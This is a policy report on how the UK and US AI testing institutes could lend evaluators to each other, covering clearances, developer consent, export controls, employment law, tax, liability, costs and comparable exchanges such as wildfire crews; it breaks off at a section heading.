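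6. The tester's American manager decides which of that information the tester needs for the work. For compartmented intelligence, the responsible agency must also agree, brief the tester on the rules and obtain a signed undertaking.

The visit request has to match the posting. The US Defense Department, which handles many such visits, has separate authorisations for a single visit, repeated visits and an extended stay. An approval for two days of meetings would not let a British tester join an American team for three months. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which may use different forms and offices, so the two institutes should check in advance which ones apply.

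The fifth step is easy to overlook because it concerns the British government more than the tester. When an American official shows a secret document to a British secondee, the United States is in effect disclosing it to Britain. The official therefore has to consider whether the United States is willing to share the information with Britain, however trustworthy the secondee may be. Under American policy on military secrets, for example, a disclosure must clearly benefit the United States and be no wider than its purpose requires.

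The "need to know" rule narrows access further. A secondee with top secret clearance who is helping to repair a cyber test has no automatic right to see biological intelligence in the same office. Neither do American staff, but they can usually ask a colleague for more access when their work changes. For a foreign secondee, a new task might require another disclosure decision. In a fast-moving emergency, it would help to define the job broadly enough at the start to cover the next few likely tasks.

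An American coming to London would go through a similar process, in which the US government would provide the assurance and the British host would decide on access. The British colleagues may also need clearances. According to *National security vetting*, SC and DV can both be necessary for certain material from another country. An American with secret evidence about a model could discuss it only with cleared members of the British team, in a room and on a computer approved for such material.

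### Markings that exclude foreigners

Some American documents are closed to a British secondee at any clearance level, including DV. The marking NOFORN, short for "no foreign nationals", means officials may not release the information to foreign governments or citizens. British officials can use the marking UK EYES ONLY to exclude Americans.

Other markings allow some foreign access. "REL TO USA, GBR" means American officials may release the document to Britain, and "REL TO USA, FVEY" extends this to all members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. ORCON ("originator controlled") means an official must normally consult the agency that produced the information before passing it on. The US institute could not remove any of these restrictions from an NSA report just because its British guest needed to read it.

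The agency that wrote the report could produce a version for the British. If the sensitive part is a source's name, the agency may be able to remove it and release the rest. An analyst could also describe a hacking method in general terms without saying which foreign group uses it. This takes time, and the people who can do it are likely to be busy with the emergency, but an evaluation expert may need only a page of technical detail from a much longer report.

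Computer access can be harder to arrange than access to a single document. Some classified American networks hold a great deal of NOFORN material, so administrators cannot give a foreign secondee an ordinary account. The host may have to provide a restricted account, a separate computer or printed copies. Printed copies would be of little use to a tester who has to examine thousands of pages of model behaviour. It would be better to keep the model and its test records on an unclassified or releasable system from the start, and move only the intelligence analysis elsewhere.

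The United States can also give certain non-citizens limited access to classified information without a full American clearance. Executive Order 12968, signed in 1995, generally reserves clearances for US citizens, but it makes an exception for foreigners with special expertise when an agency has compelling reasons to use them. Their access must be for a specific project and cannot exceed what the United States would release to their own country. Investigators must also be able to examine the previous ten years of their background.

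Limited access might suit a foreign scientist whom an American agency wants to employ for years. It is a poor way to borrow a British official in an emergency, because the investigation takes time and the official still could not see NOFORN material. Certification should be quicker if Britain has already cleared the person. If Britain has not cleared them because they arrived recently, the Americans may also struggle to examine their past ten years.

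### Which experts could not get access?

The UK institute's openness to foreign recruits helps it find good testers, but some of them would be hard to lend for classified work. Many technical roles require only basic checks, so some excellent specialists may have no security clearance for Britain to certify.

A French researcher who moved to London in early 2025, for example, would have lived in Britain for less than two years by December 2026 and would usually be unable to get SC clearance. The researcher could still test public models in the United States and, with the company's consent, unreleased ones. But the British government could not give the assurance needed for secret work, however much it trusted the researcher's judgement.

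Even with SC, the French researcher might face difficulties that a British citizen would not. The visit request includes nationality, and American permission to release information to Britain does not necessarily cover a French citizen who works for the British government. Under the usual terms of security agreements, Britain could not decide this alone. The Americans might agree if the material could also be released to France, but they would need to decide that separately.

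British citizens can have the same problem with residence. The Americans might want to borrow an engineer who returned to London in 2025 after eight years at a Californian AI company, but those years abroad could delay SC and would normally rule out DV. Vetting officials can make exceptions, and records may be easier to obtain from an ally than from other countries. Still, the institute should ask about residence during recruitment rather than in the week of an emergency.

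An American employee of the UK institute would normally need a new US clearance, because citizenship does not confer one and a former US official's access usually ends with the job that required it. An American agency would have to sponsor the clearance, and its investigators would want to know about the applicant's work for a foreign government. The person would also be representing the British government while on loan, so American officials might refuse to show them NOFORN material despite their citizenship.

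Uncleared specialists can still help in an emergency if the US institute can separate the technical fault from the intelligence. They can reproduce the fault on a public model or on a test network with invented data, and a cleared colleague can then compare the results with the real incident. This works best when someone has worked out beforehand how to separate the two, because an American team under pressure may find it simpler to exclude the foreign specialist.

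### What the AI company has to agree to

Even if a secondee has clearance, the developer of an unreleased model would normally have to agree in writing before NIST showed it to a foreign guest. The developer's existing agreement with the US institute may or may not allow for a British visitor. NIST announced in May that evaluators from "across government" could take part in tests, a phrase that most naturally means the US government.

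Even if the company has already given the same model to the UK institute, its consent to testing in London would not automatically cover a British official using the American institute's copy, especially if that copy has fewer safeguards. Each institute would have to check its own contract. A company that has worked with both, as Anthropic did on its jailbreak filters in 2025, may have little reason to refuse, but it would still want to know whether the secondee could send results home.

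The June executive order envisages developers giving the US government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". This access is subject to rules on confidentiality, intellectual property, disclosure and insider risk (the danger that someone with authorised access will leak or misuse the model). A British secondee who joined the test during that period would see the model before Britain was due to receive it.

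Whether the British government would count as a trusted partner is unclear. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the order provides no public criteria, and it discusses the category mainly as a way to give operators of critical infrastructure early access. The White House's reversal in October, which The Straits Times reported, removed an obstacle to testing in London, but it did not establish that a British official could join a restricted test in the United States.

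American export controls can block a foreign expert's access to a model even when the company consents. A Commerce Department directive to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 required a licence before any foreign person could use the Mythos and Fable models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

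A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This might not have helped a British secondee at NIST, because NIST and the UK institute may not have been among those partners. According to an Anthropic statement that MLex (2026) published on 1 July, the government then lifted the controls on both models. Mythos 5 was cleared for American organisations first, and Anthropic was to arrange wider access with the government.

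The department's legal position was open to challenge. Mayer Brown, a law firm, noted that Commerce had previously advised companies that providing remote access to software was not an export unless they also transferred technology or source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June directive. But a court case would take far longer than an emergency loan of staff, and an AI company is unlikely to defy the department in the meantime. The institutes would therefore need an official answer on export licences before a secondee logged in.

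The simplest solution would be to cover secondees in the testing agreements in advance. A clause could allow officials from the other institute to join a test if they accept the same confidentiality terms as the host's staff. It should state whether they may use model versions without safeguards, what they may report to their home institute, and what happens to their notes when they leave. If companies insist on approving each person, the clause should name someone who can answer within a day. Without such a clause, if a fault appeared in the models of all five developers that have agreements with the US institute, a British expert might have to wait for five separate negotiations before comparing them.

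## Who employs, pays and answers for a lent expert?

A lent expert would normally stay on the home institute's payroll and take daily instructions from the host. British rules make this fairly simple whether Britain is sending or hosting the expert. American law probably allows it too, but Congress did not write any of the relevant statutes with AI testers in mind, so government lawyers would have to choose the one that fits best. Pay, pensions and tax should cause little trouble over three months. The rules on liability and secrecy have gaps that the two institutes would need to close in a written agreement.

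### Lending an American to London

NIST needs legal authority to lend staff to the British government. Federal agencies can spend money only for purposes Congress has approved, and the Constitution bars federal officials from accepting pay, gifts or posts from a foreign state without Congress's consent.

A US agency could probably lend an expert to the UK institute under section 2387 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, which comes from the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. It lets the head of any agency detail an employee to "any office or position" in a foreign government. The employee keeps their federal rights, seniority and benefits, and the home agency keeps paying them. The borrowing government can reimburse all, some or none of the cost. The employee may not swear allegiance to the other country or accept "compensation or other benefits" from it. Even a London flat paid for by the British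 government might break that rule, so Britain should reimburse the US government and give the employee nothing directly.

The main difficulty is that the president must determine that the detail furthers the purposes of the Foreign Assistance Act. A 1979 executive order delegates this power, so the president need not decide personally. But the Act is mainly about aid, which Britain does not receive from the United States. A lawyer could argue that the Act's security provisions cover joint work on dangerous AI models, though an official with a few days to decide might not want to be the first to rely on that argument.

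Section 1451 of the same title of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1948, looks like a better fit. It lets the Secretary of State assign a federal employee with "special scientific or other technical or professional qualifications" to another government that wants one, if the employee's own agency agrees. The Secretary must also find that the assignment is necessary in the national interest, unless the other government reimburses the cost or pays in advance. The section does not require the loan to count as aid, but it excludes work on the organisation, training, operation, development or combat equipment of a foreign country's armed forces. An American in London would therefore have to stay out of any testing the UK institute did for the military.

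A law specific to NIST, section 278g of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, also gives Congress's advance consent for NIST employees to accept scientific or engineering positions, and pay, from a foreign government. The Secretary of Commerce must decide that this is appropriate and consistent with American interests. The government can sue an employee who knowingly accepts money without Congress's consent.

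This settles the constitutional problem, but section 278g does not state that NIST may keep paying someone who works for another government. A British top-up to a federal salary could also break a criminal law against outside supplements. Congress expressly waived that law for allowances paid to staff on detail to international organisations, but the section contains no such waiver.

| Law | Who must approve | How Britain could contribute | Main doubt |
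|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Assistance Act, 22 U.S.C. 2387 | The president or a delegate, and the agency head | By reimbursing the US government | Whether lending to Britain serves the purposes of an aid law |
| 1948 law, 22 U.S.C. 1451 | The Secretary of State and the home agency | By reimbursing the US government or paying in advance | Whether any of the work is for the armed forces |
| NIST's own law, 15 U.S.C. 278g | The Secretary of Commerce | By paying the employee directly | Whether NIST can go on paying the salary |

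On the wording alone, the 1948 law is the strongest basis for an ordinary secondment. NIST's law would suit an employee who took unpaid leave and drew a British salary, although that would be closer to a temporary job than a loan. The institutes should get a written opinion from the State and Commerce departments before they need one, because past practice may also matter.

Under section 1457 of the 1948 law, an American agency can also perform technical services for another government at the Secretary of State's request. NIST could therefore run a test for Britain from its own offices without moving anyone, though Congress wanted the department to leave such work to private American organisations that could do it adequately.

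### American exchange laws that do not fit

Two better-known federal schemes would not cover the UK institute. Section 3343 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* lets agencies detail staff to international organisations for up to five years. But the U.S. Code defines such organisations as public international bodies in which the United States participates, and the UK institute is part of one country's government. The regulations in the eCFR's *Detail and Transfer of Federal Employees to International Organizations* also require the State Department to have designated the organisation or to agree that it could be designated. The network of AI institutes that Britain coordinates could qualify only if the State Department accepted it as a public international organisation.

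The other scheme comes from the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which many American agencies use to borrow academics. It allows exchanges with state, local and tribal governments, universities and some other organisations, according to the eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*. The U.S. Code's definitions include American states and territories but not foreign governments. Britain could not get round this by placing a tester at a British university, because the regulations, as published on FindLaw, count only "domestic" institutions.

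Federal training law is a more plausible route for a routine exchange. Under *5 USC 4101*, federal employees can train with a foreign government if the president has designated it as eligible. NIST might be able to use this route to send a junior tester to London to learn the UK institute's methods. But an expert Britain borrowed to deal with a crisis would be there to work, and calling that training would invite objections from auditors.

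### Hosting a British tester at NIST

A British tester would probably come to NIST as a guest researcher on a British salary. NIST may also give foreign guests an allowance towards living costs, though its legal authority to do so is less clear than it used to be.

Until 2022, section 278g let the Secretary of Commerce pay the expenses of foreigners doing scientific or engineering work at NIST. Congress then rewrote it as one long sentence that also covers official dinners, transport for dignitaries, and support for foreign metrology institutes, which are national laboratories responsible for accurate measurement. The new text still mentions fellowships and other support for foreign scientists, but a strict reader could conclude that this support must go through international organisations and metrology institutes, and the UK institute is neither. The safest plan is for Britain to pay and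 not rely on any American allowance.

The same section exempts NIST's scientific and engineering staff from the ban on using federal money to pay non-citizens. That ban would therefore not stop the US institute from putting a British engineer on its payroll, but the institute's own citizens-only policy would.

#### Can NIST accept free help?

US federal law limits unpaid as well as paid work. Under *31 USC 1342*, officials may not accept "voluntary services" except in emergencies involving human life or property. The exception does not cover regular government work that could be suspended without an imminent threat. It might cover a British expert who helped stop an AI agent from attacking hospitals, but not one who filled a gap in routine testing.

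This rule probably does not prevent a secondment. Congress wanted to stop people from working without a contract and then asking the government for money. American government lawyers have long accepted that agencies may take free help from people who agree in writing beforehand not to claim payment. NIST's *Foreign Guest Researcher Agreement* (1996) contains such a waiver, and a British secondee would already have a salary. NIST should get the waiver signed before the first day of work, even if the secondment is arranged in a hurry.

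NIST's director can also set up a volunteer programme under section 278g–1. Volunteers would count as federal employees for injury compensation and for claims by people they harm, a protection that guests do not clearly have. But volunteers may not displace current staff or stand in for a future full-time employee. This could be a problem if the US institute wanted a British tester because it had failed to fill a vacancy.

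### Secondment under British rules

Britain can lend staff without a special statute because ministers have a general power to manage the civil service, and DSIT's outward loans show that departments use it routinely. A British tester in Washington would remain a civil servant on the same contract. The institute would need the tester's agreement to the posting and a letter setting out the changes in workplace, manager and expenses.

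Bringing in an American also involves civil service hiring rules. Departments must normally appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition, which would be pointless for a loan of one named person. The *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018) of the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, therefore make an exception for inward secondments of up to two years. The commission also has exceptions for urgent or short-term needs and for highly specialist skills. All three remain on its *Exceptions* page, last updated in August 2026.

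A department can usually apply these exceptions itself, but it needs the commission's prior approval for well-paid secondees. The threshold is the minimum salary for a director, the second-lowest grade of the senior civil service, which was £88,000 in March 2018 and has presumably risen. It applies pro rata, so a three-month posting at a high annual salary would still reach it, even if the home employer pays the whole salary. At the exchange rate implied by The New York Times's budget figures, £88,000 is about $117,000, and an experienced federal engineer could well earn more. A second loan of the same American within 12 months would need approval at any salary.

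The commission publishes the higher-paid exceptions it approves every month. Those lists might reveal whether the institute has ever hosted a senior American tester.

The commission treats an inward secondment as a kind of appointment, so the expert's nationality can matter. This is one more reason to put an American in a technical post, where nationality is rarely an obstacle.

### Pay, pension and tax

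The home institute should keep paying the normal salary and pension contributions. Moving someone to a new payroll for three months would take effort and could interrupt their benefits. The UK institute pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, according to AISI. Technical staff also get a "technical talent allowance" on top of their base salary. The secondment letter should confirm that the allowance continues abroad, because losing it could cut a tester's income sharply.

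An American on detail under either Title 22 law would keep federal pay and benefits, but the arrangement would still need rules for holidays and overtime. The simplest rule is for the host to set the working hours and the home institute to decide how much leave the person has earned and whether extra hours bring extra pay. Anyone who works nights during an emergency should know this beforehand.

Income tax should usually remain payable to the home country. Under the 2001 tax convention between Britain and the United States, only the government that pays an official normally taxes the salary, with exceptions for some residents of the other country. But this rule covers work done for the paying government, and a secondee works partly for the host government. If it did not apply, the convention's rule for short postings probably would. That rule exempts people from host-country tax on their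 pay if they spend no more than 183 days there and no employer there bears the cost of their pay.

If Britain repaid NIST for an American's salary, the British tax authority might treat the UK institute as the real employer and tax the earnings. The institutes could avoid this by each paying its own staff. An American employed by the UK institute and lent to Washington would be a special case, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

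Tax also depends on where in the United States the expert works. The US institute has offices in Washington and San Francisco, according to NIST, and California generally does not follow federal tax treaties. A British tester in San Francisco could owe state tax on three months' pay even if they owe no federal tax. The UK institute should promise to cover any extra tax from the posting.

Social security is simpler because an agreement between the two countries, in force since the 1980s, lets an employer send someone abroad for up to five years while the person pays only into the home system. The employer needs a certificate from its own government, and the person can show it if the host country asks for contributions.

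### Who gives orders, and who can end the posting?

The host should direct the technical work, while the home institute keeps the power to discipline or dismiss. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, recommends in its policy manual that the outside employers of some visiting workers agree in writing to give up supervision of the work done there. A similar clause would stop managers in London and Washington from giving a tester conflicting instructions.

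The home institute would still have to deal with serious misconduct. If a British tester copied confidential files without permission, NIST could immediately remove the tester's access and ask the British employer to recall them, but only that employer could dismiss them. The agreement should require the host to share its evidence and the tester to cooperate with an inquiry in either country. It should also let the tester refuse an instruction if following it would break British law.

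Recall is likely to matter more. NIST's 1996 guest agreement lets the guest, the home employer or NIST end the arrangement at any time. Britain could therefore call a tester home in the middle of an American test if it had its own emergency. A handover period of perhaps two working days would give the tester time to record what they had done and pass on unfinished work. Neither government is likely to give up the right of immediate recall, so the host should not make a secondee the only person who understands a critical system.

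### Liability for harm

If a British tester at NIST started an AI agent that escaped its test network and damaged a company's computers, the company would probably claim against the US government under the Federal Tort Claims Act. That law covers people who act for a federal agency in an official capacity, even temporarily and without pay, so it may well cover a guest. The 1996 guest agreement covers only the reverse case, confirming that guests must use the Act if federal employees or agencies harm them.

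The agreement also holds guests accountable for government property they damage deliberately or through negligence. A British tester who wiped a NIST server by mistake could in theory have to pay for the damage. Few people would accept that risk on a civil service salary, so the UK institute should promise to cover honest mistakes.

The gap in government liability could be wider for an American working in London. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. Britain's Crown Proceedings Act 1947 generally makes the government liable only for officers it has appointed and pays entirely from British public funds, which would not include someone on a NIST salary. An injured person might still be able to sue the UK institute for poor supervision, or sue the American personally. The Treasury can certify that the holder of a particular post would normally be paid from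 British public funds, which might close the gap.

The fairest arrangement is for the host to pay for harm caused by its instructions and for the home institute to deal with deliberate wrongdoing. This is hard to put in a single sentence under American law, because federal agencies generally cannot promise unlimited compensation from money Congress has not yet provided, so NIST would have to cap its promise or rely on existing law. British departments usually need Treasury approval for large open-ended liabilities.

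The secondee also needs cover for injury and illness. NIST's 1996 form requires foreign guests to have health insurance for the whole stay. According to NIH, the equivalent medical research agreement goes further by requiring guests to release the agency from responsibility if their research there injures or kills them. The UK institute should therefore check that its injury scheme applies abroad, and should buy the health insurance itself so that the secondee doesn't have to find a policy in the week of departure.

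### Secrets, code and conflicts of interest

A British tester would remain bound by the Official Secrets Act 1989 while in the United States. An American in London would be less clearly covered, because the Act mainly applies to Crown servants and government contractors. Ministers can extend the Act's strict rule on intelligence to other people by notifying them in writing. A signed confidentiality agreement would be more useful for protecting company secrets.

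American law has a similar gap. A criminal statute forbids federal officers and employees from disclosing companies' trade secrets, but a guest researcher is not clearly an officer or an employee. NIST's 1996 agreement instead refers guests to the Economic Espionage Act, which carries prison terms of up to ten years for stealing trade secrets. Guests must also return all physical copies when they leave.

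A bigger obstacle to testing is that the agreement bars guests from projects that might involve another organisation's trade secrets unless NIST approves an explicit written exception. An unreleased AI model almost certainly contains trade secrets, so a British tester would need this exception for much of the work they came to do. The exception would be separate from the developer's own consent.

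#### Who owns the work?

NIST's 1996 form for foreign guest researchers gives NIST an option to take all American rights to a guest's invention, and gives the US government a free licence to use it worldwide. American guests get better terms under NIST's *Domestic Guest Researcher Agreement* (2010), which lets each side own what it invents alone and both own joint inventions. NIST was still using both forms in 2019, according to a filing on omb.report, but it may have changed the foreign one since 1996. The UK institute should ask for the domestic terms. It has room to negotiate because the foreign form allows a treaty or an earlier written agreement to override its rules on inventions.

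Testers are more likely to produce code than patentable inventions. Software that NIST employees write, alone or with a guest, has no copyright in the United States. Code that a British civil servant writes as part of their job normally belongs to the Crown. The simplest solution is to let both institutes use all code written during the posting free of charge.

The two institutes should agree separately on what to publish. The UK institute gives away its Inspect software, but a private test loses much of its value if developers can train models on the answers. Findings about an unreleased model may also belong partly to the developer under its contract. The agreement should name someone who can approve the release of each result.

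Both institutes should also ask about shares, recent employers and job offers before the posting starts. Some testers have worked at the companies whose models they now examine. An American on detail would still have to follow federal conflict-of-interest law, whereas a British guest might be subject only to British rules and whatever NIST wrote into the agreement. A tester with a large holding in one developer could still help test another company's model, but even that work might affect the value of the shares, so it is safer to choose a tester with no stake in any developer.

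### What would three months cost?

This example assumes that each institute lends one tester for 90 days and pays that person's costs. The British tester earns £120,000 a year, half of it base salary. Three months' pay is £30,000. Pension contributions add about £4,300, and the employer's National Insurance, a British payroll tax, adds roughly the same. The American tester costs $250,000 a year, as assumed earlier, including pay, benefits and overheads. One pound buys about $1.33.

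Travel in either direction costs £1,500 for flights, £150 a night for housing, £50 a day for meals and other expenses, and £1,000 for insurance and visas. These are round figures, not official rates. The host also gives up a fifth of one colleague's time to help the visitor.

| Cost | British tester in Washington | American tester in London |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and employment costs | £38,700, paid by the UK institute | £46,900, paid by NIST |
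| Flights | £1,500, paid by the UK institute | £1,500, paid by NIST |
| Housing | £13,500, paid by the UK institute | £13,500, paid by NIST |
| Meals and other expenses | £4,500, paid by the UK institute | £4,500, paid by NIST |
| Insurance and visas | £1,000, paid by the UK institute | £1,000, paid by NIST |
| Colleague's time | £9,400, borne by NIST | £7,700, borne by the UK institute |
| **Total** | **£68,600** | **£75,100** |

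Most of this money is salary that both institutes would pay anyway. Each posting adds £20,500 (about $27,000) in spending, which is 0.03% of the UK institute's annual funding and about 0.3% of the US institute's. This figure excludes any extra tax and the value of the work the tester would have done at home.

NIST could reduce Britain's bill by paying a living allowance, which might be worth up to £18,000 at these rates. In the other direction, Britain could reimburse NIST's full £67,400 under either Title 22 law. Even if the UK institute paid for both testers and its own colleague's time, the total would be about £134,000, or 0.2% of its annual funding. Full reimbursement could appeal to an American institute with so little money, but reimbursing only the £20,500 of travel and living costs would achieve much the same without raising the tax question about salaries.

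## How do other allied agencies lend staff?

Wildfire agencies can put specialists from an allied country to work within about two weeks. In June 2025, 96 Australians were due at fires in Alberta ten days after Canada asked for help. Agencies can send this many people so quickly because the governments have already agreed who pays, who is liable and which qualifications count. Defence laboratories, nuclear regulators and medicines regulators also exchange staff with allies, but more slowly or in smaller numbers. They have also had to work out how to protect the host's secrets, which fire crews rarely need to do.

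### The American law on foreign firefighters

U.S. Congress' first law on foreign firefighters, the *Temporary Emergency Wildfire Suppression Act* (1988), let the agriculture secretary and other agency heads make agreements with foreign fire organisations. It became law that September, and its powers were to lapse at the end of the year, but Congress removed the expiry date in April 1989. The powers are now in sections 1856m to 1856o of Title 42 of the U.S. Code.

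The law allows loans with or without a reciprocal agreement. Under an agreement, each side gives up its claims against the other for loss, injury or death, and either can leave after reasonable notice. Without one, the agriculture or interior secretary can send or accept emergency help if that is in the best interest of the United States.

*International Support in Wildland Fire Suppression*, an archived American government page, cites the second power as the authority for help from Australia and New Zealand. The U.S. Forest Service's *International agreements support wildland firefighting efforts* describes an emergency agreement with both countries in the 2000 fire season, when officials were still working on long-term agreements. The arrangement with Canada dates from 1982.

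The law also bars either department from paying for foreign firefighting help unless its secretary finds that no American crews are reasonably available.

Under liability rules that Congress added in 2011, an agreement can treat a foreign firefighter as a federal employee for damage claims. If a New Zealand crew leader lit a controlled burn that spread to a ranch, the rancher would have to claim against the US government, not New Zealand's fire service. In return, the foreign organisation must accept liability for the American firefighters it borrows. The law covers only the agriculture and interior departments, so it cannot protect a guest researcher at NIST.

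### What the standing agreements settle

The general arrangement between the United States and Australia dates from January 2017. The National Interagency Fire Center's *Operating Plan for the Exchange of Wildland Fire Management Resources* (2026) contains the working details. The two countries' coordinating bodies signed it in June 2026, weeks before they needed it.

The plan is a "pre-contractual understanding" and doesn't oblige either side to send staff. But once one side accepts the other's request, the plan's terms all become part of a binding contract, so officials don't have to draft an agreement during a fire. They fill in a form with the posts, dates, fitness requirements and daily rate, and send it to a single office in the other country. The American office is the National Interagency Coordination Center in Boise, Idaho. The Australian one belongs to AFAC, the council for fire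 and emergency services in Australia and New Zealand.

#### Money and injuries

The home agency keeps paying its firefighters and later bills the host a flat daily rate that covers salary, overtime and hazard pay, with rest days charged at half the rate. The host also pays for travel, food and lodging. As a guide, the home agency sends its bill within three months of the firefighters' return, and the host pays within two months of receiving it.

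The home employer's injury scheme covers the firefighters abroad, and the host reimburses any extra insurance costs from a claim. The host also takes on liability for what the visitors do in good faith as part of their duties, but not for reckless acts.

#### Qualifications

The two sides agree in advance which training, fitness and experience each post needs. The host describes the posts it wants to fill, and the home agency checks its staff against the descriptions. The host then accepts their home qualifications as proof of competence, so the visitors do not have to take American exams.

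This works because all the partner countries use a version of the same command system. The National Interagency Fire Center's *International Mobilization Guide* (2026) lists equivalent posts, such as the American division supervisor and the Australian sector commander. It also notes where the match is poor. American helicopter managers deal with contracts as well as pilots, and Australia and New Zealand struggle to supply people who can do both. Canadian safety officers can order work to stop, but in Australia and New Zealand only the incident controller can, so an Australian safety adviser in Canada would have to learn to use that power.

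#### Who looks after the visitors

Each country sends liaison officers as well as firefighters. One works at the host's national centre and may arrive before the others to negotiate what the host needs. Field representatives stay closer to the fires and look after the visitors' health and safety. The host needs approval from a representative of the home country to move someone into a different job. Liaison officers can deal with disputes and paperwork while the firefighters take orders from the host.

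### How fast were recent deployments?

The Australian deployment to Canada in 2025 has the clearest timeline. AFAC received the request on 2 June, and the first 96 people were due to travel to the fires on 12 June, after briefings in Edmonton (AFAC, 2025). The date of the formal request is less certain for the two groups that went to the United States in 2026, but other records show roughly how quickly they were sent.

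| Deployment | Earliest dated step | Ready or at work | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia to Canada, 2025 | 2 June: formal request | 12 June: travel to the fires | 10 days |
| Australia and New Zealand to the US, first group, 2026 | 13 July: Australia's final numbers due | 28 July: everyone at a fire | 15 days |
| Australia and New Zealand to the US, second group, 2026 | 5 August: New Zealand still had only an informal request | 15 August: scheduled end of orientation | 10 days |

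The dates for the first group sent to the United States come mainly from *NMAC Notes* (2026), the minutes of the National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group, which allocates firefighters among American fires. The notes show that foreign liaison officers were attending its meetings by 23 July. The first five New Zealanders left home the next day, according to Fire and Emergency New Zealand's *Fire and Emergency welcomes home first deployment from North American wildfires* (2026). The notes for 28 July record that all the foreign staff had reached their fires. The request must have come before 13 July, so the full process took more than 15 days.

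The second group was larger and moved at least as fast. On 5 August, Fire and Emergency New Zealand's *First Responders* (2026) described the American request as "indicative" and said the agency was checking who was available in case the request became formal. Six days later, 57 New Zealanders, including soldiers, forestry workers and conservation staff, were due to leave, according to Fire and Emergency New Zealand's *Major deployment of firefighters heading to the US this week* (2026). States Newsroom's *Australia and New Zealand fire personnel arriving in Boise* (2026) reported that orientation would be on 14 and 15 August.

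These times leave out much of the preparation. Partner countries watch each other's fire alert levels all year, and their officials usually discuss what kinds of specialist to ask for well before the formal request. On 30 July, the American coordinating group was already expecting news of who might be available for a second group. Counted from that date, the second deployment took at least 16 days.

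American firefighters going abroad face more paperwork, which generally takes up to six weeks, according to the *International Mobilization Guide*. Agencies can do much of it before any request arrives and speed up the rest. Once a firefighter has an assignment, the documents must reach Boise at least 72 hours before the date the host needs them to arrive, or the centre cancels the order. The US embassy in the host country must also approve the trip. Federal employees normally need an official passport for work abroad, but firefighters can use their own because the travel is urgent.

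#### Numbers and length of stay

Australia and New Zealand sent two groups to the United States in 2026, one of 74 people and one of 240, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *International Support*. Utah Public Radio's *Western US firefighters are getting backup from Australia and New Zealand* (2026) quoted a liaison officer who called it the largest contingent the two countries had ever had in the United States at one time. AFAC reported that they sent 313 people to Canada in 2025. The largest recent deployment was in 2023, when the United States, by its own count, sent 2,774 people and other resources to Canada.

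Postings between the United States and Canada usually last 14 days, and those to or from Australia and New Zealand about 30. New Zealanders in North America are away for five weeks, including travel, and work two 14-day rotations. They work 80% of the days they are away, which makes the long journey worthwhile. The home agency also benefits from the experience, which New Zealand's fire service said would help it prepare for a difficult season of its own.

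### Where wildfire lending falls short

The 2026 deployment was far too small to meet the need. On 28 July, when the first group was already at work, American coordinators could not fill 306 requests for supervisors and other specialists, about four times the number of people in the group. The second group did not close the gap. According to a 14 August memo quoted in E&E News' *Firefighting resources are ‘critically low’ in record fire year* (2026), the coordinators could not "provide all requested resources for every fire".

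Well-tested paperwork can still contain contradictions. Under the operating plan, visitors are expected to work 14 hours a day. But the *International Mobilization Guide*, which American officials issued the same month, puts foreign crews in the United States under American rules, which discourage only shifts of more than 16 hours. By 28 July some visitors had met "pushback" when they told local managers they could work 14 hours a day, presumably because the managers wanted longer shifts. The plan also lets a country withdraw its people with 72 hours' notice, but the attached request form gives 24 hours. Officials could end up arguing over which applies if Australia needed its crews back urgently.

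Qualified firefighters also needed training before they could start. The Australians and New Zealanders practised getting under fire shelters, the protective sacks that American crews carry as a last resort, because crews in their own countries usually rely on specially equipped vehicles. They also had to learn to use American radios and drive engines with the steering wheel on the other side.

A more serious weakness is that neighbouring countries can have fires at the same time. Australia and New Zealand can help in August because it is their winter. Canada had received a lot of American help three years earlier, but on 28 July 2026 it had 989 active fires and was also looking for help abroad. It was competing with the United States for the same New Zealanders, six of whom went to Canada.

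### Three schemes that protect secrets

The other schemes involve information that the host cannot show to every visitor, and they also differ from wildfire lending in almost every other way.

| Scheme | Legal basis | Preparation | Usual posting | Scale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire crews | 42 U.S.C. 1856n and standing agreements | About 10 to 16 days, after earlier talks | 2 to 5 weeks | Hundreds of people in a busy year, sometimes thousands | Too few people when fires are widespread |
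| Defence scientists | 10 U.S.C. 311 and agreements with each country | About a year | 1 to 2 years | Individual placements | Too slow for an emergency |
| Nuclear regulators | Agreements between regulators on sharing safety information | Probably months | Several months to a year | Individual placements | Little access to sensitive work |
| Medicines regulators | Confidentiality agreements and 21 CFR 20.89 | None once the official is in post | Standing post | One official each way at first | One person cannot do much of the host's work |

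#### Defence scientists

The US defence department's Engineer and Scientist Exchange Program places American researchers in allied defence laboratories and foreign researchers in American ones. By law, the two sides must send people with essentially equal qualifications, and each government generally pays its own. The process takes a long time because a candidate needs a suitable project, a laboratory willing to host it and approval from both governments.

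Before a foreign scientist arrives, American officials write a disclosure letter that sets out what the host may show the scientist, up to what classification, and what is off limits. The scientist's supervisor can then answer most everyday questions without consulting foreign disclosure officials. Writing the letter takes work, but much of its wording should be reusable for the next person in the same job.

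The scheme also limits what the visitor can send home. Exchange scientists work for the host, and Pentagon policy has long barred them from also representing their own government or serving as a channel for technical information. These limits are tolerable for someone who spends two years developing a sensor, but they would defeat much of the purpose of a loan if the home government also needed to know what the visitor had found.

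#### Nuclear regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has hosted staff from foreign nuclear regulators since the 1970s, mostly so they can learn by working alongside its experts. The visitors stay on their home employers' payrolls. The commission checks each visitor's background, and the host office writes a security plan covering the rooms, computer systems and documents they may use.

With a plan like this, everyone in the office knows whether the visitor may see a file. It works mainly by keeping visitors away from sensitive material, so they generally do not see classified information or companies' proprietary data. That is acceptable for training, but an expert who came to help with a damaged reactor might need the excluded documents, and someone would then have to revise the plan during the emergency.

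#### Medicines regulators

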